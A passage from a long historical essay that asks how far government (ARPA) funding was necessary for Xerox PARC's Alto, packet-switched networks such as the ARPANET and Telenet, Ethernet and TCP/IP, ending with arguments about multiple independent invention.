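Several of the Berkeley researchers had left to start the Berkeley Computer Corporation, which designed a larger time-sharing computer. Taylor thought that, like many designers who do well with a modest first system, they had attempted far too much with their second. The company ran out of money, and its machine ended up at the University of Hawaii. Taylor tried to persuade Xerox to buy the company. When that failed, nine of its people, including Lampson, Thacker and James Mitchell, joined PARC, which probably had fewer than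 twenty staff at the time. Xerox acquired a team that had designed two time-sharing systems, the first funded by ARPA and the second privately, and had learned from the failure of the second.

The new arrivals wanted a PDP-10, a computer made by SDS's rival, the Digital Equipment Corporation, but Pake wanted them to use an SDS Sigma 7. Taylor arranged a debate between his engineers and SDS's, and his side won easily. To spare Xerox the embarrassment of buying from a competitor, Taylor's engineers built their own copy of the PDP-10. They called it MAXC, with a silent C, after SDS's founder, Max Palevsky.

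MAXC took up much of 1971 and 1972, but it led the engineers to find local suppliers, set up a workshop for building prototypes quickly and design memory boards that they later reused in the Alto. Taylor had suggested small computers with good screens as early as 1970, but Thacker and Lampson argued that this was too ambitious for a new laboratory. Thacker says progress in semiconductors had made it look possible by late 1972. The Alto's timing therefore depended on commercial chip makers such as Intel, whose memory chips went into MAXC. Public money had helped the chip industry too. According to Fong, the Air Force and NASA had bought all of its early output.

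A Xerox executive had said that a major computer would take eighteen months to build, and Thacker bet that he could build one in three. He and his colleague Ed McCreight began on 22 November 1972, and the first Alto displayed a message on 1 April 1973, a little over four months later.

### The Alto, feature by feature

Lampson traces one of the Alto's main ideas to Sketchpad, which Sutherland wrote on the TX-2 at Lincoln Laboratory in 1962. The user drew on the screen with a light pen and could then grab a shape to rotate or resize it. Sketchpad stored both the lines of a drawing and the rules that connected its parts, so the picture on the screen was a view of something more abstract. Lampson says PARC applied the same idea to other kinds of information. In its programs, a user could point at part of a formatted document, a list of messages or a set of files on the screen, change it, and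 see the effect immediately.

| Feature | Earlier work, and who paid | What PARC added |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Engelbart's group at SRI, with money from SRI, ARPA and NASA | Trials with people new to computers, and a simpler way to select text |
| Windows | Sketchpad's split screen (Army, Navy and Air Force); up to four areas on the NLS screen (ARPA and NASA) | Windows that overlap, move and change size |
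| Bitmapped screen | General research on computer graphics, much of it ARPA's | Computer memory for every dot on a page-sized screen |
| One machine per user | Clark's LINC (National Institutes of Health); Kay's FLEX machine at Utah (ARPA) | Hundreds of machines in daily use, joined by a network |
| Page-like text editing | Documents on the NLS screen (ARPA and NASA) | Typefaces and layout that looked much the same on the screen and on paper |
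| Laser printing | No known military-funded forerunner; Xerox's own laboratory in Webster, New York | Electronics that let a computer control the laser |

ARPA's influence is clearest in the mouse, which Thacker credited to NLS, not PARC. PARC studied how ordinary people took to it. Larry Tesler, who had come from Stanford, thought the mouse was a bad idea and set out to prove it. He brought in people who had never seen a computer and gave them an hour with keys that moved a cursor around the text. Then he showed them the mouse, and within a few minutes they had stopped using the keys. Tesler also taught NLS's method of giving commands to a newly hired secretary, who struggled with it. Engelbart had chosen not to make simplicity a goal, so Tesler was correcting that choice as well as refining the design.

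The bitmapped screen owed less to earlier work, and its need for memory explains why nobody had built an Alto sooner. Its 606 by 808 dots needed about 61,000 bytes, nearly half of the machine's 128,000. Refreshing the picture kept the memory so busy that programs ran at about a third of their normal speed. Thacker accepted this because he and his colleagues thought the screen was the most important part of the computer. He kept the rest of the machine simple with a technique from the TX-2, in which a single processor switched between jobs every few microseconds. The processor drew the screen, worked the disk and ran the user's program, so the Alto needed little other hardware.

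Laser printing best supports the case for private laboratories. Gary Starkweather, an optical engineer, was already working on it at Webster, where Xerox developed copiers, and he brought a prototype to PARC in 1971. The prototype swept a laser beam across the drum of an ordinary copier to build up the page line by line. PARC's engineers then added a device that turned a computer's text into signals for the laser. Taylor said in his 1988 interview with the Computer History Museum that this device was more complicated than an Alto.

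### Fong's argument, and its weaker links

Fong traces Microsoft Windows back to 1945, when Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science adviser, imagined a desk that would store and connect all of a person's documents. Bush inspired Licklider, whose office later funded the laboratories from which Taylor hired. Fong concludes that "credit also goes to government", a modest claim that he easily establishes. The Alto's designers agree with him on the main point. Lampson named time-sharing, NLS and Kay's FLEX machine as major influences and said ARPA had funded all three.

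Some of the individual links are weaker. Fong says Licklider's idea of man-computer symbiosis inspired Engelbart. But Licklider published it in 1960, when Engelbart already had his own idea and SRI's support for it. Licklider may have encouraged Engelbart and certainly funded him, but he cannot have started the work. Fong also says NASA funded Engelbart before IPTO existed, which does not fit Charles Bourne's 1963 list of sponsors.

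Fong also credits ARPA with starting time-sharing, which even Taylor did not claim for the agency. Fong links Engelbart's laboratory to the Alto's screen through Roger Bates, who worked at both the laboratory and PARC. But Thacker writes that he designed the screen's controller himself, and he credits Bates with a disk controller in 1975. Fong includes John Warnock, a co-founder of the software company Adobe, among the Utah students whom Taylor brought to PARC. Warnock studied at Utah, but he joined PARC in 1978 after working for Evans and Sutherland's graphics company.

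These corrections don't change the main line of descent, because Taylor, Lampson, Thacker and Kay all came to PARC from work that ARPA had funded. But they show that a historian looking for a single source can easily credit it with too much. In recollections held by Dynamicland (2014), Kay traced his ideas about programming to Sketchpad and the ARPANET, but also to the Norwegian programming language Simula, a Burroughs computer, algebra and biology. Fong's method could therefore also trace Microsoft Windows to Oslo, where Simula was developed.

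Tracing PARC's people and ideas back to ARPA also cannot show that ARPA was necessary. IEEE Spectrum estimates that PARC employed close to half of the world's top hundred computer scientists in the mid-1970s. Even if that estimate is too high, the field was small and ARPA had funded many of its best people, so any company that wanted experienced researchers in 1970 would have hired some whom ARPA had funded.

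Comparing PARC with the rest of Xerox is more informative. The laboratory at Webster had the same owner, and copier profits funded both. Starkweather developed the laser there, but Taylor recalled that Starkweather's boss thought he was wasting his time, and another manager warned Goldman that nobody at Xerox's nearby base in Rochester would listen to him. At PARC, Taylor immediately wanted to use the laser in a computer printer. SDS had plenty of computer engineers, but by Taylor's account its Sigma 7 had none of the features that had made the 940 popular, and customers cancelled their orders. Neither Webster nor SDS is known to have had many of ARPA's people, and neither produced anything like the Alto.

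This suggests that ARPA's training mattered, although the comparison is far from perfect. Webster existed to improve copiers and SDS to sell computers, so PARC's researchers had much more freedom as well as a different background. Much of the evidence also comes from Taylor and Goldman, who both took pride in PARC. Without ARPA, Xerox would most likely still have opened a laboratory and developed a laser printer, but it would have staffed its computer group with people who had much less practice at building interactive machines, and so would have reached something like the Alto later. How much later depends on how quickly such people would have learned, which PARC's history cannot show.

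### What the private side added

PARC did work that was difficult to do in ARPA's university laboratories. Thacker wrote that the laboratory built complete systems and used them every day, which took larger groups and more time than a university could usually support. Taylor thought that universities made such projects harder by rewarding individual publications over teamwork. ARPA had supported a large team at SRI for more than a decade, so government money could pay for such work, but Xerox gave its researchers the means to build hundreds of computers.

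Xerox also paid for research whose results it could not sell for years. Lampson said that PARC tried to work five to ten years ahead of the market by building machines too expensive for anyone to buy. He estimated that an Alto would have cost $40,000 as a product in 1974. Ten years later, a personal computer with four times the memory and disk space, though only half the display, cost about $3,500, a fall of roughly 22 per cent a year. The National Research Council argued that companies avoid research that pays off so far in the future. PARC is a clear exception, though Xerox had large profits and expected its main business to slow down.

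Other companies brought the results to the public. In 1979 Xerox bought about $1 million of Apple's shares, and in return PARC showed the Alto to Steve Jobs and about a dozen of his colleagues that December. Adele Goldberg, one of Kay's closest colleagues, at first refused to give the demonstration because she suspected Apple would take the technology, but Xerox's management overruled her.

Historians disagree about how much Apple took from its visit to PARC. The Computer History Museum's *Xerox PARC* says that the visit reinforced similar work already under way, and that Apple wrote the software for its Lisa computer from scratch. Tesler, who gave one of the demonstrations and joined Apple seven months later, said that Apple "completely redefined" the Lisa afterwards. Before the visit, by Fong's account, the Lisa had no mouse and could display only ready-made characters. Tesler may have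 overstated his former employer's influence, but Fong describes specific changes. Apple's earlier work was also not wholly independent of PARC, because Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project in the spring of 1979, had spent a good deal of time there in the early 1970s.

Apple made its own improvements, reducing the mouse to one button, putting a single row of menus at the top of the screen and letting people drag icons and open them with a double click. The Lisa failed in 1983 because it was expensive and slow, but Apple put much of the Lisa's interface into the cheaper Macintosh the following year. Around fifteen former PARC researchers eventually worked at Apple.

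Microsoft learned from both companies. Charles Simonyi, who had written much of the Alto's main text editor, showed the machine to Bill Gates in November 1980 and joined Microsoft three months later, where he led the development of Word. Gates saw a Macintosh prototype in 1981 and started work on Windows soon afterwards. The first version came out in 1985, but its windows could not overlap. Fong dates the first fully functional version to 1990. By then companies had been paying to develop the Alto's ideas for seventeen years. IPTO had existed for about half that long when PARC hired its first researchers.

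### Why Xerox sold so little of it

By 1976 about 200 Altos were in use at PARC and elsewhere in Xerox, and the researchers proposed a version for mass production. Xerox turned it down on 18 August, partly because until that year nobody at the company had the job of turning PARC's prototypes into products. One member of PARC's staff admitted to IEEE Spectrum that they had assumed somebody would pick the work up. Taylor blamed managers who did not understand computers, including the physicists who ran PARC.

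The managers were cautious even about printers, which they understood much better. In 1972 a government weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, asked for bids to supply five laser printers. Xerox did not bid, because an executive with a background in accounting feared losing $150,000 if the printers needed as many repairs as copiers did. Two years later a committee was about to choose a rival technology for Xerox's computer printers. Goldman commandeered a company plane, flew two vice-presidents to California overnight to see the laser printer working, and got the decision changed, but the product still did not come out until 1977.

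Xerox had some good reasons to hold back the Alto. At $40,000 it would have found few buyers in 1974, and by Lampson's account PARC's programs had serious gaps. The researchers designed for their own needs and seldom did any accounting, so they never thought of the spreadsheet. Spreadsheets persuaded many businesses to buy much cheaper computers descended from hobbyists' kits. The Star, the commercial successor Xerox launched in 1981, had a far more consistent design than the Alto but was complex and slow. Apple made similar mistakes with the Lisa two years later, and succeeded only after it brought the price down.

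Several of PARC's researchers left rather than wait for Xerox to improve. Tesler spent his last year there taking a portable computer, the Notetaker, around the country to show to executives, each of whom sent him to another. He also met Apple's engineers and realised that PARC no longer had all the good people. Kay, Tesler and Simonyi left in 1980 and 1981, and Taylor, Thacker and Lampson had left by mid-1984.

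Their departures fit the economists' argument that a company struggles to keep the benefits of fundamental research. Xerox paid for the Alto, but Apple, Microsoft and others earned most of the money from its ideas. A company that foresaw this might have refused to build the Alto, so there is good reason to doubt that private laboratories would reliably do such work. Yet according to IEEE Spectrum, profits from the laser printer more than repaid everything Xerox invested in PARC during the laboratory's first ten years. The laser printer, Xerox's most profitable invention from PARC, was also the closest to its existing business and owed the least to ARPA.

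## Checking what telephone and computer companies did about networks

In the early 1960s the Air Force offered to pay AT&T to build a packet-switched network, and AT&T refused. ARPA did not start building its own until 1969. Networking is the closest this history comes to a direct test of what companies would have done, because engineers took the idea to companies and later recorded the responses.

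### The network AT&T would not build

In about 1960, Paul Baran began working at RAND on how the Air Force could send orders to its missiles after a Soviet attack. The obvious way was to use AT&T's long-distance telephone network, which passed calls through a hierarchy of switching centres. But RAND's analysts found that an attack on American missile bases would destroy that network even if it was not a target. Baran told Wired in 2001 that AT&T would not give RAND maps of the network, so RAND got them "through the back door".

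Baran's first scheme relayed short messages between ordinary AM radio stations. An Air Force laboratory successfully tested a version with a dozen stations, but commanders told him they needed to send much more than an order to fire. He then designed a network with no centre, in which each station connected only to its neighbours. He simulated random attacks and found that, with about three times the minimum number of links, an enemy could destroy more than half the stations and the rest could still reach one another.

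Messages in such a network might pass through many stations, and an analogue telephone signal was too poor to use after about five links. Baran therefore wanted everything to be digital, including speech, because each station could then read the signal and send out a clean copy. Stations would cut messages into blocks of a standard format. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) argued that this allowed the switches to be fairly simple. A station would keep a copy of each block until the next station confirmed that it had arrived. If no confirmation came, it would send the block by another route.

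In a companion volume, Baran (1964) priced the equipment for a network of 400 switching stations that could serve 100,000 people at once. The Conversation's *How the Internet was born* puts the cost at $60 million, or $600 per simultaneous user, but it is unclear whether that was a total or a yearly cost. Either way, the military could have afforded it, since one estimate at the time put its communications spending at about $1 billion a year.

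Baran visited AT&T's headquarters many times. On one visit an older engineer asked him whether he really meant to open a switch in the middle of a conversation, then rolled his eyes at his colleagues. The digital specialists at Bell Laboratories understood the design, and Ed David, an executive there, invited Baran and a senior AT&T engineer to his house to help them understand each other, but it didn't help. When the Air Force offered to fund the network, AT&T replied that it would not work and that "we're not going into competition with ourselves". These stories come from Baran, who told them decades later and had reason to resent AT&T. But not wanting to compete with itself is an ordinary commercial reason, and a monopoly could easily have meant it.

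RAND recommended in 1965 that the Air Force go ahead without AT&T, and accounts differ on what happened next. The Conversation says the Air Force turned the proposal down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* (1997) says the Air Force backed it vigorously, which matches Baran's account. Day (2024) wrote in a mailing list exchange, in *Internet-history Digest, Vol 50, Issue 6*, that AT&T finally agreed but Baran withdrew because he expected the company to do the job badly. Vint Cerf wrote in the same exchange that the Defense Communications Agency, which ran long-distance communications for all the armed services, had turned Baran away.

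Baran's account explains most of these differences. An Air Force committee approved the design, but the Department of Defense then ruled that the job belonged to the Defense Communications Agency, whose staff knew only analogue equipment. Baran thought they would fail and discredit the idea for ten years, so in 1966 he persuaded a friend in the Pentagon to withhold the money. The project therefore ended inside the government, for reasons that had little to do with AT&T's refusal. John Day has probably confused the Defense Communications Agency with AT&T.

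RAND published the design, so other companies could have taken it up. An engineering journal carried a summary in March 1964, and a magazine with a circulation of about 160,000 carried an abstract that August. No company is known to have tried to build it. This is modest evidence that companies were behind, though anyone who wanted to send data between cities still had to deal with AT&T.

### Who wanted to build the ARPANET

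Some companies had already connected computers. Bolt Beranek and Newman's *A History of the ARPANET* (1981) mentions an experiment at Bell Laboratories in which linked computers shared work with reasonable success for several years. It also mentions a Westinghouse network that kept track of stock, and calls SITA, the airlines' reservation network, "surprisingly advanced in concept" for the mid-1960s. Each network did a specific job for its owner, and BBN thought the techniques would not transfer easily to general use, though it was writing for ARPA about its own achievement. The examples show that businesses would pay for networks when they had a specific use for them.

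ARPA's first long-distance experiment linked a computer at Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts to one at SDC in California. Lawrence Roberts found that the two machines could work together without much trouble, but that the telephone connection was slow and unreliable. He then planned a packet-switched network for the laboratories ARPA funded. Most of them did not want it. Roberts told the Charles Babbage Institute that their leaders would have voted against it because they preferred having their own computers to sharing them. He told the laboratories that ARPA would buy no new machines until they had used up the computing capacity available through the network. So users as well as companies were reluctant, but ARPA could overrule its users in a way that a company selling a service could not.

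In July 1968 ARPA invited about 140 companies to bid for the switching computers, and around a dozen did. According to Katie Hafner and Matthew Lyon's *Where Wizards Stay Up Late* (1996), IBM and Control Data declined because they thought no computer was small and cheap enough to put at every site. BBN, which won in January 1969, used a minicomputer that Honeywell already sold. IBM was wrong about the cost, perhaps because it was thinking of its own large machines. The bids show that around a dozen firms thought they could build a network if somebody else paid, but they are little evidence of whether any of those firms would have paid for one themselves.

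AT&T supplied most of the lines and treated ARPA as a customer for circuits. Roberts could lease fast lines fairly cheaply under a bulk rate open to the government, so AT&T was not trying to stop the network.

The ARPANET was also cheap. History of Computer Communications' *Networking* estimates that ARPA spent $3.5 million on the switching computers in the first four years and about $10 million on the whole project, out of total spending of $833 million. A large company could easily have afforded $10 million. If companies held back, they did so because they doubted that the network would work or that anybody would buy the service.

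### AT&T's second refusal

By 1971 the ARPANET worked, but ARPA had no legal authority to run a communications service. Roberts looked for a private operator that would take over the network while letting the military keep its preferential use. AT&T turned him down, and BBN showed little interest.

In a version of this story that circulates online, the government offered AT&T the whole network in 1977 for about a million dollars. The 1971 date is much more believable. History of Computer Communications takes its account from an article Roberts published in 1978, and ARPA no longer had the network to offer in 1977, since the Defense Communications Agency had taken it over in July 1975. No price is known for the 1971 offer. AT&T declined responsibility for a research network with 18 sites, almost all of them government contractors or universities, on which the military would always come first.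 That was much less attractive than "the Internet", which people sometimes say AT&T turned down.

AT&T's engineers and ARPA's also disagreed about what a network was for. *The Backbone Introduction* (2018), an essay on the Technics History site, describes AT&T's engineers as custodians of a single complex machine, responsible for everything between one caller and the other. ARPA's engineers wanted a network that just carried data, and thought its operator should not ask what the data was.

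AT&T did eventually enter the market. Leonard Kleinrock, whose laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, had the first ARPANET connection, described its attempts in *History of Tier 1 Networks* (2026), a message to the same mailing list. He says that AT&T discussed a packet-switching service in the later 1970s, then announced a different one for 1979, and deployed neither. In 1983 it launched Net 1000, which sold large companies storage and computing along with data transmission, but these companies already had their own computers and did not need AT&T's. Kleinrock says that AT&T closed Net 1000 the following year after losing about $1 billion, though he was writing from memory and both the date and the loss may be inexact. If the loss is roughly right, it was about a hundred times what the ARPANET had cost in its first four years, or about forty times after inflation. By 1983,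 at least, AT&T was willing to risk money on data networks, but it designed one that its customers did not want.

### What a monopoly's refusal can show

AT&T's refusals are the best-known evidence that companies would not have built the Internet, but AT&T was a regulated monopoly. Its equipment had to keep working with telephones and switches installed decades earlier. In 1956 it settled a federal antitrust suit by agreeing to stay out of businesses other than regulated communications. It therefore could not sell computing services, and in the 1960s the line between communications and computing was unclear. Regulators decided only in 1980 that AT&T could offer services that combined the two, through a separate subsidiary. That accounts for part of the delay before Net 1000.

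The settlement allowed AT&T to work for the government, so it does not explain why AT&T turned Baran down. AT&T's wish to avoid competing with itself is a better explanation. In a competitive market, a rival telephone company with no old network to protect might have accepted the Air Force's money.

Military officials were no more open to the idea. When Roberts gave talks about packet switching, people from the Defense Communications Agency booed and hissed, and told him that the switching computers would run out of memory. The agency's staff had no profits to protect, but like AT&T's older engineers, they had spent their careers on circuits that stayed open for a whole call. That experience probably shaped both groups' views as much as who employed them.

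AT&T may also have judged the market correctly. Kleinrock and his colleagues thought at the time that AT&T was foolish, but he now thinks its decision made sense in the short term, because a national service would have cost roughly a billion dollars and few customers wanted to send data. A company can reasonably wait for demand to appear, so a refusal in 1965 or 1971 does not mean that it would never have built a network.

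These points weaken the evidence considerably. In the earlier invented example, a company's refusal raised the probability that private firms were far behind from 50 per cent to 78, but that company was free to choose. A protected monopoly would probably refuse even if other firms were close. If AT&T's refusal was 80 per cent likely with firms far behind and 60 per cent likely with firms close, it raises the probability from 50 per cent to only 57.

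Still, closing ARPA would not have made the telephone industry competitive, so any private network would have had to come from smaller firms that leased AT&T's lines.

Roberts thought that outside money could have overcome the resistance within AT&T. He had seen General Telephone (GTE), the second-largest telephone company, spend about $50 million on a packet switch for voice calls and then cancel it after he left. He said such a project would have worked at AT&T if ARPA had paid for it, because nobody could have stopped it halfway. Baran's experience suggests otherwise, since AT&T refused to start even when the Air Force offered to pay.

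### The networks that companies did build

BBN had seen itself as a government contractor and dreaded dealing with the Federal Communications Commission, the telephone regulator. It set up a committee to study whether to run a commercial network. Three members left in frustration and used venture capital to found Packet Communications in July 1972. They thought the ARPANET's technology was public property because the public had paid for it. BBN decided to compete and recruited Roberts to run a subsidiary called Telenet. History of Computer Communications says he announced his departure from ARPA in October 1972, whereas the Charles Babbage Institute lists him as IPTO's director until 1973.

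The regulator approved both companies. Packet Communications never raised enough money and failed, but Telenet opened its service in 1975 and sold shares to the public in 1977. GTE bought it in 1979 for about $58 million. BBN received $13.9 million on its investment of $5.3 million, a decent but unexceptional return. Telenet is good evidence that private investors would pay for packet switching once ARPA had shown that it worked, but not that they would have done so earlier, because its technology, president and parent company all came from the ARPANET.

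Tymnet is better evidence that private companies would have built networks without military funding. Tymshare, a time-sharing company, built it from about 1970 to connect customers to its own computers. A customer dialled a small computer in a nearby city, which sent many customers' typing over one leased line. This was much cheaper than a long-distance call for each customer, so the network had an obvious commercial purpose. Tymshare later opened it to other organisations' computers. The company had no ARPA contract for the network, although it had built its business on SDS 940 computers, which came from ARPA's project at Berkeley. Tymnet reached the market before Telenet.

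Computer manufacturers, by contrast, developed networking to sell more of their own machines. IBM announced its Systems Network Architecture (SNA) in 1974, and Digital brought out DECnet soon afterwards. The Computer History Museum's *2017 CHM Fellow Lawrence G. Roberts* notes that every major computer maker had its own networking standard. IBM's relied on a central mainframe to control the terminals attached to it, while DECnet let Digital's minicomputers communicate as equals. Both worked well for customers that bought from one supplier.

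EDP Analyzer (1978), a newsletter for managers of company computer departments, described how the French electricity and gas utilities planned a network on which any terminal could reach any relevant program. They chose to build it on a public packet-switched service that the French telephone authority was about to open. The utilities were state-owned, but private firms with several makes of computer had the same problem connecting terminals to programs.

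Consumer services came last. CompuServe began in 1969 by selling time on an insurance company's computers and opened to home users in 1979. IBM and Sears started Prodigy in the 1980s. Subscribers could read news, shop and write to one another, but only within the service they paid for.

| Network or rules | Who could join | Who controlled the rules | Could different makers' machines connect? |
|---|---|---|---|
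| ARPANET | ARPA's contractors and other approved sites | ARPA and the researchers it funded | Yes |
| IBM's SNA | IBM's customers, each on its own network | IBM | Mostly IBM's own, or machines that imitated them |
| Digital's DECnet | Digital's customers, each on its own network | Digital | Mostly Digital's own |
| Tymnet | Paying customers | Tymshare | Yes, mainly to link terminals to computers |
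| Telenet | Paying customers | At first Telenet, then an international telephone body | Yes |
| CompuServe | Subscribers | CompuServe | Yes, but only to reach CompuServe's services |
| TCP/IP | Anyone could use the rules; until the 1990s the main network was largely for research and government | ARPA's researchers, later an open group of engineers | Yes |

Telenet comes closest to TCP/IP. Roberts helped get the international committee of telephone authorities to approve X.25, the rules for connecting a computer to a packet-switched network, in record time. Any manufacturer could follow X.25, and it remained a major standard for well over a decade. But X.25 was designed for networks that a telephone company or similar carrier would run and charge for. A university or business could more easily connect its own local network to everybody else's with TCP/IP.

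Membership of the ARPANET was very limited. Of its 46 sites in June 1974, government agencies had 20, universities 14, contractors seven and other companies only five. Its rules were developed more openly. From 1969, the researchers who wrote them circulated numbered working papers, called Requests for Comments, so that everyone involved could suggest changes.

This openness arose because ARPA had paid for computers of many makes and wanted them to work together, whereas IBM benefited if its customers found it hard to buy from other companies. A large private buyer could have had the same motive as ARPA. In the early 1980s General Motors, which had factory machines from many suppliers, drew up rules for connecting them and pressed the suppliers to adopt those rules. This was about ten years after ARPA's work, and General Motors based its rules on an international standard then in preparation.

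### Did Ethernet begin the Internet?

In the 2012 newspaper dispute, Crovitz argued that the Internet began with Ethernet. Robert Metcalfe and David Boggs began developing Ethernet at Xerox PARC in 1973 to connect Altos to one another and to a shared laser printer. It joins computers within a building or a group of buildings. In the original version, all the computers shared one cable. A computer with data to send waited until the cable was quiet, then transmitted a packet labelled with an address. Every other computer received the signal, but only the one with that address kept the packet. If two computers started transmitting at almost the same moment, their signals collided. Both detected the collision, stopped and tried again after a random delay, which made a second collision unlikely.

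The random delay came from ALOHA, a radio network at the University of Hawaii whose stations were on different islands and shared one radio channel. A station transmitted whenever it had something to send, and if no acknowledgement came back, it waited for a random time and repeated the packet. Metcalfe had studied both ALOHA and the ARPANET in his doctoral research. ARPA had funded ALOHA after the university sent in a proposal, although Roberts's office knew nobody there.

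ALOHA's method was simple but wasteful. Suppose that stations attempt on average G packets, including repeats, in the time it takes to send one. A packet gets through only if no other station starts within one packet's length before it or after it. If stations transmit at random, the chance of that is e^(−2G), so the share of the channel's capacity that carries successful packets is

S = G × e^(−2G)

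S is greatest when G is one half, where it equals 1/(2e), or about 18 per cent. More than four-fifths of the channel goes to waste even at the best level of traffic.

Ethernet did far better because its computers listened for other signals before sending. Two packets could collide only if the second computer started sending before the first one's signal had reached it. A signal takes about five millionths of a second to travel along a kilometre of cable, whereas PARC's first Ethernet took more than a thousandth of a second to send a packet of 500 characters. The period in which a collision could occur was therefore less than a hundredth of the time needed to send one packet, instead of the time needed to send two, so most of the cable's capacity could carry useful data. PARC's contribution was substantial, and it built on a method that public money had paid for.

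A single Ethernet could have no more than about 256 computers and could not stretch across a city. Connecting several Ethernets, or an Ethernet and a different kind of network, needed another set of rules. PARC wrote one, called PARC Universal Packet, or PUP. The museum curator Marc Weber, who is otherwise critical of Crovitz, agrees that Metcalfe helped to pioneer the linking of networks. Weber dates PARC's first experiments to about 1973, the year Cerf and Robert Kahn started to think about TCP/IP, and notes that a European project may have linked two networks before either PARC or Cerf and Kahn did. PARC also ran PUP over leased telephone lines and the ARPANET, so Cerf's remark that PARC's scheme linked networks of a single kind understates what it did.

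PUP is thus the best evidence that a private laboratory could have invented something like the Internet, though the Internet did not come from it. Xerox kept PUP secret, and Weber says it only partly influenced the rules in use today. PUP was also hardly independent of public money, since PARC had benefited from ARPA.

Xerox joined Digital and Intel in 1980 to publish Ethernet as a standard that any manufacturer could use, and Ethernet became the usual way to connect computers in an office. Soon afterwards, Xerox published much of PUP's successor, Xerox Network Systems. Companies such as Novell based their own products on it, but each changed the rules to suit itself, so one company's network often could not exchange data with another's. Publishing the rules was evidently not enough to produce one open network, and somebody also had to give companies a reason to keep to the same version.

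### How TCP/IP spread

Kahn's interest in linking networks came from a military project. In the early 1970s ARPA was developing packet radio, a wireless network similar to the ARPANET, so that computers in moving tanks and trucks could exchange data. It was also experimenting with satellite networks. Kahn wanted to join these networks to the ARPANET, although they worked at different speeds and lost packets in different ways.

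Kahn and Cerf published a way to connect different networks in May 1974. The sending computer gives each packet an address that has the same form on every network. A gateway, a machine between two networks, reads the address and passes the packet on in whatever format the next network uses. The computers at either end check what has arrived and resend anything missing, so the networks between them can be simple and don't have to be reliable, and their owners hardly have to change them. In November 1977 the researchers used a van full of radio equipment to send data across three different networks.

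By the early 1980s ARPA required every computer on the ARPANET to use TCP/IP. It also funded Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system, which included TCP/IP and which universities could get cheaply. The National Science Foundation then chose TCP/IP for the network it began setting up in the mid-1980s, with lines up to 25 times as fast as the ARPANET's. Universities connected their campus Ethernets to it. By the end of 1992, shortly after the foundation decided to allow commercial traffic, a million computers were on the Internet.

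Public money therefore paid for the design of TCP/IP and helped it gain many users before companies had much interest in it. But for about ten years the official favourite was a rival set of rules, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which telephone authorities, computer makers and governments were drawing up through international committees. In 1988 the US government itself told its agencies to start buying OSI products. Weber calls the victory of TCP/IP in about 1990 something of a surprise, and gives part of the credit to a grassroots community of developers. TCP/IP worked, was cheap, and already had users while the committees were still completing OSI.

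### Private networks without ARPA, and an open one

Private computer networks would almost certainly have existed without ARPA. Airlines had one in the 1960s, and Tymshare built Tymnet because it saved money. IBM and Digital had customers with offices in many cities and would have produced networks for those customers in the 1970s. Roberts, who had every reason to stress ARPA's importance, said that somebody would eventually have developed the technology, though not in the same period. Without ARPA, a public packet-switched service in the United States would probably have come some years after 1975, since ARPA's former contractors were the first to start one. In January 1974 Baran, whom ARPA had hired to study the ARPANET's future, reported that the network could carry additional data more cheaply than any existing alternative. After that, companies could enter the business with much less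 risk.

It is much less certain that private firms would have produced an open network. The largest computer makers preferred to keep their customers, and each consumer service kept its customers separate from those of the others. In the same study, Baran worried that a few firms might dominate packet switching. He recommended a consortium that would enforce common standards, divide payments between networks and let new firms join. The Department of Defense discussed the alternatives for another year, then gave the ARPANET to the Defense Communications Agency, which Baran had not trusted with his own design in 1966.

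Without TCP/IP, networks would most likely have used some combination of X.25 and OSI. Telephone companies earned money from traffic whichever computers it came from, and big customers wanted their machines to work together, so there was commercial pressure for common rules. ARPA demonstrated TCP/IP across three networks in 1977, while OSI products were still arriving in about 1990, which suggests that researchers would have waited roughly ten years longer. The delay for the general public could have been shorter, because hardly anyone outside research and government could use the Internet before the early 1990s. Both estimates are rough, and they may be too low, because the people who wrote X.25 and OSI had learned from the ARPANET.

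A network of this kind would have been open to every make of computer, but telephone companies would have run most of it. The Internet's gateways passed on whatever they received, so Tim Berners-Lee could add the World Wide Web in the early 1990s without asking a network operator to change anything. Net 1000 suggests that AT&T would have wanted to supply such services itself.

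## Looking for similar inventions made without ARPA

People outside ARPA's programme also invented packet switching and the mouse, which suggests that neither idea depended on ARPA's money. How strong this evidence is depends on how separate the inventors were from ARPA's programme, who paid them, and whether their work led to a widely used system.

### The argument from multiple invention

In 1922 two American sociologists, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made separately at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they held that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. This condition matters here because ARPA paid for preconditions as well as inventions.

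Another sociologist, Robert Merton, took the idea further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which means that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. One of his cases comes close to an experiment, because the chemist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished when he died in 1810, and other people later made them without knowing of his work. Merton (1963) also remarked that engineers, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all drawn attention to multiple discovery over the previous century and a half, which gives his hypothesis some support.

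In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley applied the argument to patents. Patent law is supposed to reward inventions that others in the field would not have made, but Lemley argues that two or more teams independently arrived at nearly every important invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for a telephone on the same day. Lemley says this happens because new demand or a sudden fall in the price of a component reaches many inventors at once, most inventions are small steps from earlier ones, and inventors draw on the same published knowledge.

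In a 2011 post on the patent site IPWatchdog, John Howells and Ron Katznelson attacked Lemley's use of his sources and called his scholarship unreliable. Lemley complained in *Lemley Responds* (2011) that they had resorted to insults. Even if his histories are accurate, they treat inventions made years apart as simultaneous. Walter Hunt made a sewing machine ten years before Elias Howe, and Robert Fulton patented his steamboat decades after other claimants. Such gaps hardly matter to somebody asking whether Howe was a lone genius, but they matter a great deal for ARPA, because that dispute is about how many years its money saved.

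Lists like these also leave out inventions that only one person made. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, cautions that they show multiple discovery is possible, but not how common it is. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to address this by searching the citations of more than 40 million journal articles for papers that later researchers cited in place of the earlier work those papers had built on. They treated two papers that displaced the same predecessor as one breakthrough made twice. They found many such cases, and concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable in the right conditions and that funding helps determine how and when they happen.

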